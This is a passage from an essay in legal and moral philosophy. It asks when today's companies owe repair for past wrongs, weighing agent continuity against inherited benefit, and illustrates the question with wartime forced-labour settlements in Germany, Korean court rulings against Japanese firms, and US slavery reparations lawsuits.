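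Diamantis also argues that a company could use reform to escape liability only once, because it would remain liable until it had lost the disposition to commit the wrong again. But one large fraud may be enough for the people who planned it, and they can then work somewhere else.

Sometimes a company is guilty of a crime although no individual is. In the case behind the cash-reporting example, an appeal court upheld the Bank of New England's conviction even though all the employees involved had been acquitted. If such a bank reformed in time, nobody would be left to punish. Diamantis compares this to the death of a human criminal, which also leaves a crime unpunished. Unlike most deaths, however, a company's reform could be a deliberate way to avoid a fine.

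### Whether the same fault means the same company

A more basic problem is that an unreformed fault shows that a company is dangerous, but not that it committed a particular crime. Suppose a rival bank hires Fells Wargo's head of sales, who introduces the same quota of eight accounts per customer, and the regulator discovers this before the rival's staff have opened any false accounts. The rival now has the trait, and got it from Fells Wargo through an unbroken causal chain. Read literally, Diamantis's test implies that the rival is Fells Wargo and committed its fraud. The regulator has good reason to ban the quota, but no reason to punish the rival for false accounts opened at Fells Wargo.

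One could avoid this result by requiring the trait to be passed on through a merger, a spin-off or the company's own continued operation, which are the cases Diamantis has in mind. But then the theory needs some other account of what makes a company continue, and the trait alone no longer determines whether blame lasts.

Reform also seems to require the company to survive. When the board appointed the safety officer in 1975, it was correcting a fault in its own company. If that company ceased to exist as soon as the correction took effect, then no company went from being dangerous to being safe.

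In defence, Diamantis points out that people who say "I'm a different person now" often mean that they have lost the motives behind an earlier wrong, and that others give this some moral weight. He suggests that time limits on prosecution may partly reflect the same thought. He also thinks courts can take reform more seriously in companies than in people, because they can inspect a company's pay scheme and compliance rules but can't reliably inspect a person's motives. This is a good argument for treating a reformed company more leniently, but it doesn't show that the original wrongdoer has gone, since a burglar who reforms is still the person who committed the burglary.

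The other defence is open to lawyers who regard corporate personhood as a useful fiction. They can adopt whatever rule best prevents crime without having to discover whether a company is really the same one that did wrong. This position is coherent, but it depends on the rule's effects, which nobody has yet measured. It also gives up the claim that an unreformed company deserves punishment because it is the one that did wrong. Collins's descent view, on which a successor can inherit blame through features that developed from its predecessor's, keeps a link to the past without requiring the successor to be the same entity.

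Diamantis applies this only to punishment and leaves civil claims and restitution to other rules. He speaks of identity "for purposes of criminal law", so the packaging company could count as a different company from the polluter in a prosecution but as the same company when the town sues for clean wells. The reform of 1975 would therefore not reduce the town's claim. Khoury and Matheson similarly separate blame from repair. They think Leon at 530 no longer deserves any blame for the massacre but may still have to compensate its victims if he benefited from it.

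## Owing repair because of an inherited benefit

Anna inherits a painting from her father. Years later Ben shows her that her father stole it from Ben's mother. Anna did nothing wrong and is not the same agent as her father, but most people think she should give the painting to Ben. So people can have a duty to repair a wrong they did not commit. If this is also true of companies, the town may not need to prove that today's packaging company is the agent that buried the waste in 1938. It might be enough that the company still holds the money the managers saved by burying it.

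The painting is an easy case, however, because it never belonged to Anna. The philosopher Bernard Boxill notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Black Reparations* that someone who finds a lost wallet has no right to keep it, even if it is worthless. Anna's duty to return the painting likewise doesn't depend on having benefited from it, so she should return it even if she hates it and keeps it in the attic.

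Now suppose that Anna's father sold the painting for $50,000 and used the money to open a bakery, which Anna runs today. He spent the money on ovens and flour long ago, and most of what the bakery has earned since then came from Anna's work. If she owes Ben anything, it is because the theft left her better off. Similarly, the dye company saved money by not carting its waste away, and has since spent that money on machines, wages and dividends.

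### Why a beneficiary might have to pay

In *On Benefiting from Injustice*, the political philosopher Daniel Butt imagines four farmers on an island. Each needs 200 kilos of a root crop a year to live. A works from dawn to dusk and grows 700 kilos, while B, C and D work less and grow 200 each. D secretly diverts an underground river to steal water from B and C, but gets the engineering wrong and sends the water to B's land. B harvests 400 kilos, C and D harvest nothing, and D dies. C will die too unless somebody hands over 200 kilos. A has more to spare, but Butt thinks B has a special connection to C's plight, because B's extra crop came from the act that ruined C's.

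Butt argues that beneficiaries can also owe compensation when nobody's life is at stake. He adapts a case from Robert Fullinwider, who thought that people who benefit involuntarily owe nothing. A man's neighbour pays builders £500 to resurface the neighbour's driveway, but an enemy of the neighbour switches the instructions and the builders resurface the man's driveway instead. Butt agrees that the man need not pay £500 if the new driveway is worth less than that to him, since paying would leave him worse off than if nothing had happened. But if he would gladly have paid £200 for it, he can give his neighbour £200 and be no worse off.

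This limits the duty. A beneficiary has to pay only until it is no longer better off because of the wrong, and because the payment is compensation, it need not exceed the victim's loss. The beneficiary therefore owes at most the smaller of its remaining gain, *G*, and the part of the loss that nobody else has made good, *L*. Butt generally expects the wrongdoer to pay first, which may reduce *L* to zero.

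Butt thinks the duty exists because condemning an injustice commits people to undoing its effects when they can do so without becoming victims themselves. Someone who refuses, he argues, is like a person who says the local bully was wrong to throw a child's ball over the fence but won't give the ball back. In *'A Doctrine Quite New and Altogether Untenable'*, Butt adds that beneficiaries choose to keep the benefit even though they didn't choose to receive it.

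The title comes from David Hume, who objected to paying for repairs to his house that he had not ordered. If he had to pay, he argued, tradesmen could go round Edinburgh repairing whatever they liked and billing the owners. Butt's principle wouldn't entitle those tradesmen to payment, because it covers only benefits that come from a wrong, and the money goes to the victim of that wrong, not to someone who did unwanted repairs.

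Kershnar (2002) presents a harder case for Butt in *The Inheritance-Based Claim to Reparations*. Jim is the second-best tennis player in the world. A racist mob with no connection to Jim stabs the best player, Frank, and Jim's income triples because he now wins more tournaments. Kershnar thinks Jim doesn't owe Frank the extra two-thirds of his winnings, and many people would agree. *The Normative Implications of Benefiting from Injustice* (2014) similarly concludes that benefiting creates a strong duty to give up the gains only when other factors are present.

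One relevant difference is that Jim still had to win his matches, whereas B's extra 200 kilos took no extra work. Another is that the mob wasn't trying to help Jim, and Butt thinks the duty is most pressing for those the wrongdoer meant to benefit. The managers of 1938 buried the waste to save the company money, so on both counts the saving looks more like B's crop, while the profits that later staff earned by designing and selling packaging look more like Jim's winnings.

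### Unjust enrichment and giving up the whole gain

The law of unjust enrichment has a similar but narrower rule. People can sometimes recover what others have gained at their expense, even if nobody did anything wrong. For example, if someone pays $1,000 into a stranger's bank account by mistake, the stranger normally has to give it back.

Courts are much more reluctant to make people pay for benefits they didn't ask for when those benefits aren't money. Butt explains that this is because tastes differ. The man with the new driveway can say that he preferred the old one, and a court can't easily prove him wrong. This defence doesn't work for money, and Butt suggests that a corporation's gains may be easier to measure than an individual's. The dye company, for example, couldn't plausibly claim that lower costs were of no value to it.

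Robert Goodin, a political theorist, defends a duty to give up ("disgorge") gains from historical wrongs. He thinks this duty is attractive because it requires less information than other responses, so people can apply it when they can no longer establish who did what to whom. Innocent beneficiaries could give up all or part of the gain, in cash or in kind. Where even the gain is hard to trace, Goodin thinks general redistributive taxation might be a tolerable approximation.

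Full disgorgement can require much more than compensation. In another of Kershnar's examples, Jane has $10,000 invested at 6%. Susan steals it and buys shares that rise to $200,000. If this takes five years, Jane has lost about $13,400, including interest. If Susan then dies and leaves the shares to a son who knows nothing about the theft, the son owes Jane at most about $13,400 on Butt's account, but full disgorgement would require him to give up the whole $200,000.

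### Who can claim the money

Even if a company should give up a gain, we still need to determine who should receive it. Kershnar points out that if Alice steals Betty's car and uses the proceeds to send her own daughter to medical school, making the daughter pay an unrelated stranger would only move the windfall from one innocent person to another. When the original victims are dead, claimants need to explain why they should receive the money.

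The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives two possible explanations, both developed for the descendants of people enslaved in the United States. According to the *harm argument*, slavery began a chain of harms that reaches people alive today, who can claim compensation for their own losses. According to the *inheritance argument*, enslaved people had a right to reparation that nobody honoured, and their descendants inherited that right along with any other property.

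The two arguments can support very different sums. Suppose an employer owed a worker $1,000 and never paid. The worker's great-granddaughter could inherit a share of that claim even if she is rich and the employer's refusal never harmed her. If instead the family's resulting poverty kept her from getting an education, she might be entitled to much more than $1,000 under the harm argument.

Both arguments are mainly about who can claim repair, while agent continuity and inherited benefit are about who owes it. A claim against a company for a very old wrong therefore usually needs one argument of each kind.

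A debt can also leave innocent people with less by reducing the estate they inherit. Boxill takes an argument from John Locke that is like Carnes's about the careless driver's family. Victims have a claim on a wrongdoer's estate before the children inherit it, although Locke would let the children keep what they need to live. The claim holds even if the wrongdoer did not profit from the wrong. For example, a slaveholder who lost money on his plantation but owned houses elsewhere would still owe reparation out of the houses.

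### How inherited benefit differs from agent continuity

| | Agent continuity | Inherited benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes | The agent that did the wrong | Anyone who still holds gains from it |
| How much | What the victims lost | For Butt, the remaining gain or the unrepaired loss, whichever is smaller |
| Does the gain cap the debt? | No; the agent owes even if it lost money | Yes, unless the holder has wrongly refused to pay |
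| Does an apology make sense? | Yes, for the act itself | Not for the act, though the holder can regret how it came by its wealth |
| What ends the duty | Full repair, or the end of the agent | Repair by anyone, or the innocent loss of the gain |

The philosopher Janna Thompson describes a paradox about apologies from people who owe their existence to a past injustice. If they are glad to be alive, it is hard to see how they can sincerely regret the injustice. She suggests that they can regret that they owe their lives and possessions to it. Butt accepts this, but thinks such regret conflicts with keeping things they could hand over.

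Companies, too, can owe their existence to a wrong, which makes Butt's cap hard to apply. Anna's bakery would never have opened without the theft, so we can't compare how well off it is with how well off it would have been. It seems more sensible to ask which of its assets came from the stolen money.

A claim based on inherited benefit can also become one based on agent continuity. Butt argues that beneficiaries stay innocent only if they act reasonably promptly once they have a duty to pay. If the packaging company learned in 1990 how the pollution behind its savings had harmed the town and refused to help, it committed a new wrong and may owe more than the original gain. The town could then hold the company responsible for that refusal, even if the company was not the same agent as the polluter of 1938.

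### What $100 of unpaid wages comes to after 165 years

Suppose an employer withheld $100 in wages 165 years ago. With compound interest at an annual rate *r*, the debt today is 100 × (1 + *r*)^165 dollars, which is about $2,600 at 2% and about $313,000 at 5%. With simple interest, which is charged only on the original $100, the debt at 5% is $925.

Two historians who agree on every fact about what the employer did could still disagree about the size of the debt by a factor of a hundred, partly because they disagree about what the payment is for. If it is meant to make up the worker's loss, the right interest rate depends on what the worker would have done with the money, and a poor family would probably have spent most of it on food and rent. If it is meant to remove the employer's gain, the rate depends on what the employer earned with the money. An employer that reinvested everything at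 5% might hold $313,000, but few businesses go 165 years without paying dividends or suffering large losses.

The number of heirs also matters because, as Kershnar notes, an inherited claim gets divided among more and more people. If the number of heirs doubled every 30 years, there would be about 45 today. Each would get about $58 at 2%, less than the original $100, or about $6,900 at 5%.

Unpaid wages are also easier to price than the other harms of slavery. Boxill thinks unpaid labour was perhaps the least of those harms, and lost liberty has no market price. Kershnar suggests asking how much money a person would want for accepting a small risk of enslavement and dividing that amount by the risk, so someone who wanted $1 million for a 10% chance would be due $10 million. He admits it is hard to say what people in the victims' circumstances would have asked for. A calculation like this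 can show that an old debt is not trivial, but the figure depends on the method and rate chosen, and quoting it to the nearest dollar obscures that.

### Gains that have gone and shares that have changed hands

A company may no longer have the gain. If the dye company's rivals also buried their waste, competition could have forced all the companies to cut prices, and the savings would have gone to cloth buyers. The company could also have lost the money in a bad year. In either case, it would owe nothing on the benefit argument, provided it lost the gain innocently. This limit is one reason the town would do better to show that the company is still the agent that polluted the wells.

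George Sher raises a related doubt about losses. He argues that victims deserve compensation only for the "automatic effects" of a wrong. After several centuries, he says, most of the difference between their descendants' actual position and the one they would have had without the wrong comes from what other people have done since. Butt replies that this makes lasting effects harder to prove but not impossible, and that a severe injustice can itself damage people's ability to recover.

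Shareholders have a different complaint, which is that they can lose money to repair a wrong they never gained from. Suppose the company is worth $100 million, of which $10 million comes from the wrong, and it has a million shares. An investor who buys a share today pays $100, so the seller has already collected the $10 that came from the wrong. If the company then pays the town $10 million, the share falls to $90 and the investor loses $10.

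The usual reply is that the company owes the money and still has it, whatever its shareholders paid. This is correct but incomplete. The company's money is legally separate from its shareholders' money. Investors also take the risk that a company has debts they don't know about, and once the claim is public, the share price should reflect it. If buyers think there is an even chance that the company will have to pay, the share should cost about $95. An investor who buys at that price and then objects to the company paying wants to keep a discount that the town's claim created.

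But this reply depends on treating the company as a beneficiary in its own right. Someone who thinks that only human beings can benefit would have to pursue the former shareholders, most of whom would be dead or impossible to find. And even if the company should pay, an investor who bought shares before anyone knew about the waste loses money. The law often accepts a similar result for stolen goods. In some places an honest buyer has to return them without compensation, though in others the buyer can keep them.

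### Descendants who would not otherwise have existed

Compensation for harm is supposed to put people in the position they would have been in without the wrong. But slavery affected who met whom and when they had children, so today's descendants of enslaved people would never have been born without it. This is the non-identity problem, and Kershnar concludes from it that slavery itself probably did not harm these descendants in a way that calls for compensation.

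Boxill replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the descendants can complain about later wrongs. He imagines Tom and Beulah, who are freed from slavery but never compensated, and their daughter Eulah. Slavery may be part of the reason Eulah exists, but if the government had compensated her parents a year after her conception, the same Eulah would have grown up less poor. She therefore has a claim for the harm the government did to her by continuing to refuse them compensation. Her children can make the same argument about the refusal to compensate her, and so on to the present.

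Nahshon Perez objects that the original wrongdoers are dead and that people living now have not wronged the descendants. Boxill answers that each generation produced new wrongdoers who kept the old harm going. This answer is easier to defend when a single company has refused to pay all along, although the claimants would still have to show how much harm each refusal did.

The inheritance argument avoids the problem because heirs can collect a debt even if the original wrong didn't harm them. Kershnar accepts this but still rejects the descendants' claim, partly because families lose money, sell claims and disinherit people, so the money might never have reached today's descendants. This objection seems too demanding, since a bank can't keep a dead customer's savings on the ground that the customer would probably have spent them.

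### When circumstances change

Jeremy Waldron argues that when circumstances change, an arrangement that began as an injustice can become just. He calls this the supersession thesis, and explains in *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis* that he first developed it for the European settlement of countries such as Australia and New Zealand. In his best-known example, two groups on a savanna each have a waterhole. One group greedily forces its way into the other's waterhole while refusing to share its own. Then a drought dries up every waterhole except the one they invaded. Waldron thinks the intruders are now entitled to share it, because they need the water to live.

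In *Compensation and Overcoming of Historical Injustice*, Loewe (2024) thinks that people's legitimate expectations strengthen Waldron's case. For instance, the invaders' grandchildren may have planned their lives around a waterhole they had good reason to think they could use.

Boxill accepts that the owners may no longer be able to expel the invaders, but says they can still claim compensation for the water the invaders took before the drought. Harrison's *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution* (2021) likewise distinguishes returning what was taken from repairing the damage. The owners might also regain their exclusive right if the rains refilled the other waterholes.

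Waldron's argument therefore supports letting a present holder keep using a particular thing more strongly than it supports cancelling a debt. If the dye company had seized a field in 1938 and the town's only hospital now stood on it, the field's former owners might have no right to make the hospital leave, but they could still ask the company to pay for the field.

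## Wartime forced labour claims against German and Japanese companies

German and Japanese companies forced millions of people to work for them during the Second World War. Many of these companies have since split up, merged or simply changed their names. When former workers sought compensation, mostly from the 1990s on, judges and governments had to decide whether today's companies should pay for the wartime forced labour.

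### IG Farben and its successors

BASF, Bayer, Hoechst and several other German chemical companies merged in 1925 to form IG Farben. During the war it built a factory near Auschwitz using prisoners from the camp. The Allies seized the company in 1945 and in the early 1950s divided most of its business among new companies, the largest of which took the old names BASF, Bayer and Hoechst. IG Farben itself stayed on the company register until 2012 as a shell "in liquidation" that dealt with its remaining debts and claims.

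IG Farben's breakup was a real case like the dye company's split into Packaging and Pigments, except that the factories and most of the staff went to the successors, the legal person stayed with the shell, and some of the managers took new posts. Fritz ter Meer, an IG Farben director whom a Nuremberg tribunal convicted over slave labour, became chairman of Bayer's supervisory board in 1956.

Norbert Wollheim, a former prisoner who had worked at the Auschwitz factory, sued the shell of IG Farben in the early 1950s. After he won in the first court, the shell agreed to pay DM 30 million to surviving forced labourers, according to the *founding history* of the EVZ ("Remembrance, Responsibility and Future") Foundation, a German body that later paid many other forced labourers. The first money therefore came from a body that had kept IG Farben's debts but almost nothing of its organisation. That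 made sense in law, but if blame depends on procedures, habits or people, the successors were more to blame than the shell.

### The American lawsuits

In March 1998 Elsa Iwanowa sued Ford and its German subsidiary, Ford Werke, in New Jersey. Judge Joseph Greenaway set out her allegations in his ruling, Greenaway (1999), *Iwanowa v. Ford Motor Co*. German troops abducted her from Rostov in 1942, and a representative of Ford Werke bought her along with 38 other teenagers. She drilled holes in engine blocks for military trucks until 1945, slept in a hut without heat or running water, and was never paid.

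Iwanowa's case relied heavily on the claim that Ford Werke had benefited from forced labour. According to her complaint, forced labourers made up half of the company's workforce by 1943, and its annual profits doubled between 1939 and 1943. The company put the profits into reserves and new production capacity, which helped it make money after the war while much of the German economy was in ruins. Iwanowa asked for all the economic benefits of her forced labour, as well as the value of the work and damages for her treatment.

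She also had a strong case on continuity. Ford Werke had been in business since 1925, and CNNMoney (1998) reported her claim that Ford had kept its wartime production manager and made him vice president for European operations. Ford asked the judge to dismiss the case on five grounds, including time limits and postwar treaties, but it did not argue that Ford Werke had become a different company.

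Greenaway dismissed the case in September 1999. On the same day, in *Burger-Fischer v. DeGussa Ag* (1999), another federal judge in New Jersey, Dickinson Debevoise, dismissed similar claims against Siemens and Degussa, a company that refined gold taken from concentration camp prisoners. He held that the post-war treaties had absorbed individual claims into the claims of states. He also held that whether those treaties gave victims enough was a political question he had no power to decide.

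The claimants had offered to limit their claims to the companies' unjust profits. Debevoise replied that he would still be redesigning the reparations agreements, with no legal standard for how much to award. He said, however, that every significant German industrial company took part in the war effort and "no doubt profited" from it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Suits Against German Companies Dismissed*.

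These cases failed even though the claimants had good arguments from both continuity and benefit. The judges mainly decided who should deal with such claims and what the deadline was for bringing them, so the rulings are not evidence against either argument.

### The foundation of 2000

The lawsuits still put pressure on the companies. Degussa, Siemens, DaimlerChrysler, Bayer and others had already agreed to set up a fund to end the lawsuits, according to a report in the Detroit Free Press that September. Other claimants had sued dozens of well-known firms, including IG Farben's three main successors, and appeals were likely.

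In August 2000 the German parliament created the foundation "Remembrance, Responsibility and Future". Under its founding law (EVZ Foundation, 2000), German companies and the federal government each contributed DM 5 billion. About 6,500 companies took part.

The foundation paid up to DM 15,000 (about €7,700) to people who had done forced labour in concentration camps, ghettos or similar places, and up to DM 5,000 (about €2,600) to people whom the Nazis had deported to work in other harsh conditions. By 2007 it had paid €4.4 billion to 1.66 million people in 98 countries, an average of about €2,650 each.

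Under the law, a worker's family could apply for a labour payment only if the worker had died after 15 February 1999, so the families of most forced labourers received nothing. The negotiators wanted to help survivors while they were still alive, and paying every heir would have made each payment much smaller.

In return, the companies got what the negotiators called "legal peace". Each recipient had to give up any further claim against German companies over Nazi injustice, with exceptions such as claims for looted art, and the law excluded other claims. The foundation could not receive its first money until the companies had adequate legal security. The *Agreement Between the Government of the United States of America* (2000) and the German government provided for the US government to tell American courts that dismissing such cases would serve its foreign policy interests. The statement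 did not oblige a judge to dismiss a case, but it gave companies strong support.

The fund's total was negotiated rather than calculated from anyone's losses or gains. In *Germany* (2026), an article by the German broadcaster DW, the historian Constantin Goschler recalls that the claimants' side wanted at least a two-digit number of billions, while the payers wanted at most a two-digit number. They settled on DM 10 billion, which he calls "pure negotiation psychology". Historical studies that DW cites put the cost of compensating all the forced labour at DM 180–220 billion, so the fund covered roughly 5% of it.

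### Why companies without a wartime past paid

Some of the companies that contributed had never used forced labour, and some were founded after 1945. The companies' fundraising body asked each firm for about a thousandth of its annual turnover, whatever the firm or its predecessors had done in the war. A software company could therefore be asked for more than a small engineering firm that had used prisoners as workers.

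Agent continuity can't explain contributions from companies founded after the war, because a company founded in 1960 did not exist in 1943. Inherited benefit explains them slightly better, because a new company might have gained from suppliers, customers or machinery that had themselves gained from forced labour. But on Daniel Butt's account, beneficiaries owe no more than whatever part of the gain they still hold, and nobody tried to work out how much that was for these companies.

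A better explanation is that German companies paid as a group to solve a shared problem. The lawsuits threatened their reputation in the United States, one of their largest markets. The law also defined "German enterprises" broadly enough to protect any company headquartered in West Germany or, later, reunified Germany, regardless of when it was founded. Younger companies that had bought older ones had a more direct reason to want protection. Some companies appear in the EVZ Foundation's list of contributors under names they took after the war or as part of groups that bought them.

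Self-interest does not fully explain why companies contributed. In *Remarks of Stuart E. Eizenstat*, his speech at the signing, the chief American negotiator said that hundreds of contributors faced no legal risk anywhere and that the fund would pay people whose employers no longer existed (Eizenstat, 2000). Claims based on continuity or benefit could not have helped those workers, because such claims need a defendant that has survived or still has the money. Companies that join together to pay can take on duties that none of them had before.

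"German business" was not a group agent in 1943, since it had no procedure for making decisions as a whole. Any collective responsibility it had in 2000 came from companies choosing to organise and accept it, not from a single agent having survived the war.

Eizenstat noted that the companies had always denied legal responsibility, but he praised them for accepting moral responsibility for the actions of their "corporate predecessors". That phrase is compatible with today's companies being different agents from the wartime ones. In the law's preamble, however, the Bundestag declared that German enterprises which took part in the injustice "bear a historic responsibility and must accept it", which is easier to read as a statement about companies that had survived.

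The "moral responsibility" in the settlement was closer to a duty to repair than to blameworthiness, and the companies could accept it without admitting a legal debt. They accepted that former workers had a serious claim on them, but they paid a fixed sum and owed nothing more if it proved too small.

Leibinger (2025), in *Grußwort zum 25-jährigem Jubiläum*, a speech he gave as head of the Federation of German Industries, said that German industry had profited from forced labour and that the foundation came shamefully late. Born in 1967, he denied that later generations bear guilt for Nazi crimes, but he expressed a "collective shame" as a German and as the federation's president. He also described payment as a kind of active repentance. People normally repent of wrongs they did themselves, so this description makes most sense if he was speaking for a nation or an industry that had continued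 through the change of generations.

### Whether Nippon Steel was the same company

In Asia, by contrast, the company's survival became an issue in court. Nippon Steel, founded in 1934, used Korean workers at its Japanese mills during the war, when Japan ruled Korea. Lee and Lee (2019), in *Yeo Woon Taek v. New Nippon Steel Corporation*, describe how some of them answered an advertisement that seemed to offer technical training, but had to do dangerous work under constant surveillance with no time off.

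The company dissolved in 1950 as part of the break-up of large Japanese firms under the Allied occupation. Its steel business went mainly to two new companies, Yawata Steel and Fuji Steel, which merged in 1970 to form a new Nippon Steel. Postwar Japanese laws allowed companies to leave their old debts behind when they reorganised.

Two former workers sued the new company and the Japanese government in Osaka in 1997. They lost in 2001, and Japan's Supreme Court ended the case in 2003. According to Webster's *South Korea Shatters the Paradigm*, the Osaka court dismissed the case on the grounds that the new company was legally distinct from the one that had used the workers and that a 1965 treaty had settled their claims.

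The two men sued again in Seoul in 2005, together with other former workers. The Seoul District Court also held that the old and new companies were different legal persons, and an appeal court agreed. The Korean Supreme Court reversed this in 2012 because the old company's assets, managers and workers had in substance passed to the successors, which carried on the same business. It added that letting the company use Japan's post-war reorganisation laws to escape its debts to Koreans would violate Korean public policy. When the case returned to the Seoul High Court, that court accepted that the old company had dissolved under Japanese law but let the workers pursue the new one.

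The Supreme Court confirmed its approach in December 2023 in a case against Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, another company that split up after the war and later reunited. Asia Business Daily's *Supreme Court Confirms Partial Victory for 'Victims and Bereaved Families' Against Japanese* quotes the judges as saying the old and new Mitsubishi "maintain substantial identity". The judges found no error in how the lower court assessed the identity of foreign corporations, and upheld awards of 90 million won per victim. On the same day, the court upheld an award of 50 million won against the shipbuilder Hitachi Zosen, in a ruling that mostly concerned the treaty.

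"Substantial identity" is looser than strict identity, which would rule out Yawata and Fuji both being the old Nippon Steel, just as it did for Packaging and Pigments. One could still see the company of 1970 as the old one, like a watch that has been taken apart and reassembled. On that view, the 1970 merger makes the workers' case stronger than it would have been against Yawata or Fuji alone.

The public policy argument, however, is about fairness, not identity. The court thought it would be wrong for a company to keep the old business while leaving the workers' claims with a company that no longer existed. It could have held that some debts pass to the new owner of a business, without deciding that the companies were the same.

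### The treaty and the time limits

Only a small part of the litigation concerned the identity question. A worker also had to show that the 1965 treaty did not bar the claim and that it was not too late to sue.

| Decision | Same company? | Does the treaty bar the claim? | Is it too late? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osaka District Court, 2001 | No | Yes | Not a ground that Webster gives |
| Seoul District Court, 2008 | No | Not a ground that Lee and Lee give | Yes |
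| Korean Supreme Court, 2012 | Yes | No | No |
| Korean Supreme Court, 2018 | Left the 2012 view in place | No | No |
| Korean Supreme Court, 2023 (Mitsubishi) | Yes | No | No |
| Korean Supreme Court, 2025 and 2026 | Not the main issue | Followed the 2018 view | No |

Under the 1965 treaty, Japan gave South Korea $300 million in grants and $200 million in loans, and the two countries agreed that claims between them and their nationals were "settled completely and finally". In October 2018 the Korean Supreme Court nevertheless voted 11 to 2 to uphold awards of 100 million won (about $84,000) to each of four Nippon Steel workers. The majority held that the treaty settled ordinary debts, not the workers' claim for suffering caused by a company's part in illegal colonial rule.

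This reading is debatable. Webster thinks the treaty's plain wording seems to rule out such claims. One of the eleven judges, Lee Ki-taik, agreed that the treaty ruled them out but felt bound by the 2012 decision. Three others reached the majority's result by arguing that South Korea had given up only its own right to press its citizens' claims.

This reading of the treaty also made a claim based on inherited benefit unattractive. The money Nippon Steel saved by not paying its workers closely resembles unpaid wages, which were among the demands Korean negotiators presented before the treaty. The workers did better by asking for compensation for their suffering. That is a claim against the wrongdoer, so it mattered more whether the company they sued was the same one that had wronged them.

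Time limits mattered more in later cases. Korean law normally gives victims three years from when they learn of a wrong, or ten years from the wrong itself, but the courts allow extra time if something made it impossible to sue. The family of Jeong Hyeongpal, who had worked at a Japanese steel mill from 1940 to 1942, sued Nippon Steel in April 2019. The suit was in time if the three years ran from October 2018, but about four years late if they ran from the 2012 decision. Asia Business Daily's *Supreme Court Confirms Victory for Forced Labor Victims' Families in Damages Suit* reports that in December 2025 the Supreme Court chose the later date and upheld an award of 100 million won in total. In August 2026 it upheld 80 million won for another family on the same basis.

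Nippon Steel refused to pay after the workers won in 2018, and their lawyers had a court seize some of its shares in a Korean joint venture. In 2023 the Korean government offered to have a government-affiliated foundation pay in the Japanese companies' place. Some victims rejected the offer. Jiji Press' *S. Korea's Top Court Upholds Damages Ruling against Nippon Steel* mentions concerns that the foundation may run short of money.

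One of the foundation's donors was POSCO, a Korean steelmaker built partly with Japanese money from the 1965 treaty. POSCO had benefited from a settlement that left the workers out, though it had not wronged them itself, so its donation is one of the clearer examples of a company paying because it benefited. For victims who want the company that used their labour to accept responsibility, however, money from POSCO is a poor substitute.

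### The French and Dutch railways

The French national railway, SNCF, and its Dutch counterpart, NS, ran trains that carried Jews towards the Nazi camps. Both railways still exist, so the main dispute was about how responsible they were for transport that the occupiers or the state had ordered.

In 2006 a court in Toulouse ordered the French state and SNCF to pay damages to the Lipietz family. According to Webster, a higher court overturned the decision and France's highest court for such cases ended the claim. Under a 2014 agreement with the United States, the French government provided $60 million for deportees whom earlier French schemes had not covered, though Webster puts the figure at $65 million. The agreement also protected SNCF from further claims in American courts. The state therefore paid for a claim that people had made partly against the railway.

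NS paid in its own name. After a campaign by Salo Muller, whose parents the Nazis had deported by train and murdered, NS announced in 2019 that it would pay €15,000 to each survivor and smaller sums to widows, widowers and children. No court had ordered it to pay. NS expected the scheme to cost tens of millions of euros, while press reports estimated that it had earned about €2.5 million in today's money from the deportation trains, so it was doing more than returning the fares.

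### How the grounds worked in practice

Inherited benefit was a strong reason to approach these companies, but it did not determine how much they paid. The German companies' contributions depended on turnover, the Korean awards were for suffering, and NS paid far more than it had earned from the trains. This may be partly because wartime gains are hard to trace, and partly because repaying a profit seems too small a response to people whom a company enslaved or helped send to their deaths.

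Corporate continuity mattered most when a court had to make an unwilling company pay. The Korean judges had to connect Nippon Steel to the company that had used the workers' forced labour before they could order it to compensate them. Negotiators in Germany did not have to settle whether the companies were the same agents as before, because the companies had agreed to pay either way.

The German settlement is weak evidence of what any one company owed. A company may pay to end a lawsuit it would probably win, and an 80-year-old survivor may accept €2,600 because they could die before a better offer comes. But settlements can do much more good than litigation. The German foundation paid 1.66 million people within seven years of its creation. The four workers in the Nippon Steel case were each awarded about ten times the foundation's highest individual payment, but the award came 21 years after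 the first lawsuit in Osaka, when only one of them was still alive.

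## Slavery claims against banks, insurers and other companies

Claims over slavery in the United States come from descendants, because nobody enslaved there before 1865 is still alive, whereas some of the people whom German and Japanese companies forced to work lived long enough to sue. The slavery claims also often involve more mergers, purchases and failures between the company that did the wrong and the company that exists today. The conduct was often legal, too, as when a Louisiana bank accepted enslaved people as security for a loan, which broke no Louisiana law.

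### The descendants' lawsuit

From 2002, descendants of enslaved people sued banks, insurers, railways and tobacco companies in federal courts around the United States. A panel of judges combined the cases in Chicago. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists Aetna, New York Life, Lloyd's of London, FleetBoston, Lehman Brothers and Union Pacific among the defendants. JPMorgan Chase was also a defendant.

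The plaintiffs accused the companies of conspiracy, unjust enrichment and conversion (wrongfully taking or using someone else's property). They also relied on a civil rights law that gives all citizens equal property rights, though most of the conduct predated it. They mainly wanted the companies to give up their profits from dealing with slaveholders.

The trial judge, Charles Norgle, dismissed the case in January 2004. The plaintiffs rewrote their complaint, and he dismissed it again in July 2005. He thought that the plaintiffs had sued too late, that they had shown no connection between themselves and the companies, and that reparations were a political question for Congress and the president.

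The plaintiffs appealed, and Posner (2006) gave the appeal court's decision in *In Re African-american Slave Descendants Litigation*. He agreed that courts could hardly decide a general claim for reparations for slavery. But these plaintiffs only wanted the court to apply ordinary law to particular companies, so he decided the case on other grounds.

The main obstacle for the plaintiffs, who were descendants of enslaved people, was standing. To sue in an American federal court, a person has to show that the defendant injured them. The plaintiffs argued that many of the companies were from northern states, which had banned slavery and dealings that supported it. If the companies had obeyed those laws, they said, slaveholders would have paid more for insurance, transport and credit. On their account, there would then have been less slavery, so some of their ancestors would have earned wages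 and left money to their heirs.

Posner thought too many steps in this causal chain were doubtful. Higher costs might have lowered the price of an enslaved person without freeing anybody. Economists can study how wealth passes down the generations on average, but they can't work out how much richer a particular person would be today if an insurer had refused one policy in the 1850s.

Asking for the companies' profits instead of compensation did not solve the problem, because a court can take away a wrongdoer's gain only to remedy a legal wrong. Posner held that a wrong to an ancestor is not a wrong to the descendants. He also doubted that any gain was left. If insurance was competitive in the 1850s, Aetna would have earned no more than a normal return and paid it out to its shareholders long ago.

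The point about shareholders is a difficulty for claims based on inherited benefit. The point about competition is weaker, because a company that earned only a normal return on insuring slaveholders still made money from it. In any case, the court dismissed the case before hearing evidence about what Aetna earned or kept.

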